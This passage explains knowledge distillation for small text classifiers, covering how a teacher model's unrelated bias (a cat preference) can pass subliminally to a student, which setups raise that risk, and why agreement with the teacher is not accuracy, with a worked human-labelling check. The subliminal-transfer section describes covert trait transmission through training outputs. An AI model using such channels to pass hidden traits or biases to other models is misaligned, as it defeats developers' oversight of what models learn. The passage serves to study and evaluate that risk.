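Subliminal transfer is probably a minor risk for a small text classifier with a different architecture from its teacher. The student usually starts from different weights, and the teacher supplies probabilities for a few classes instead of tens of thousands of tokens. With two classes, the student gets only one independent number per text. In Li, Ying and colleagues' digit experiment, transfer was much weaker with one spare output than with ten. A film-review classifier also has few ways to express an unrelated trait, such as a preference for cats.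 But none of these experiments used such a classifier, so the size of the risk is unknown.

The risk is higher if a developer builds the student from the teacher's layers or fine-tunes both from the same pretrained model. Using text about the task may reduce the risk without removing it. When Li, Ying and colleagues had their biased teacher respond to medical questions instead of number prompts, the student named the cat 34.3% of the time, down from 90.8% but still far above the usual 3%. A bias that directly affects the classes is a more obvious danger, because a student of any design learns it from the teacher's probabilities.

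### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement with the teacher is easy to measure because it requires no human labels, but every mistake the student inherits raises the score. Stanton and colleagues trained a student that matched its teacher on more than 99% of handwritten digits, but the teacher was only 84 to 86% accurate, so the student was wrong on about one digit in seven.

A student can become less accurate as it agrees more with its teacher. When Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into another of the same design, the student was at first more accurate than its teacher. As they added generated images, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. A student can only be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing with it, so raising agreement removes some disagreements where the student was right, as well as those where it was wrong.

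For a two-class task, a student that agrees with a 90%-accurate teacher on 90% of texts could be anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate. Its accuracy is 80% if the teacher is right every time they disagree, and 100% if the student is.

Agreement with the teacher can also mislead a developer who is comparing students, because a more accurate student tends to agree with a good teacher more often, even if it has learned nothing from that teacher.

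A developer can find out whether the student or the teacher is more accurate by having people label only the texts on which the two disagree, because on all other texts they are both right or both wrong. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 real reviews, and the human labels match the student on 60 and the teacher on 40. The student is then two percentage points more accurate on this sample. To estimate the student's overall accuracy, the developer also needs human labels for a random sample of the reviews on which they agree, because any mistakes the student inherited are among those reviews.
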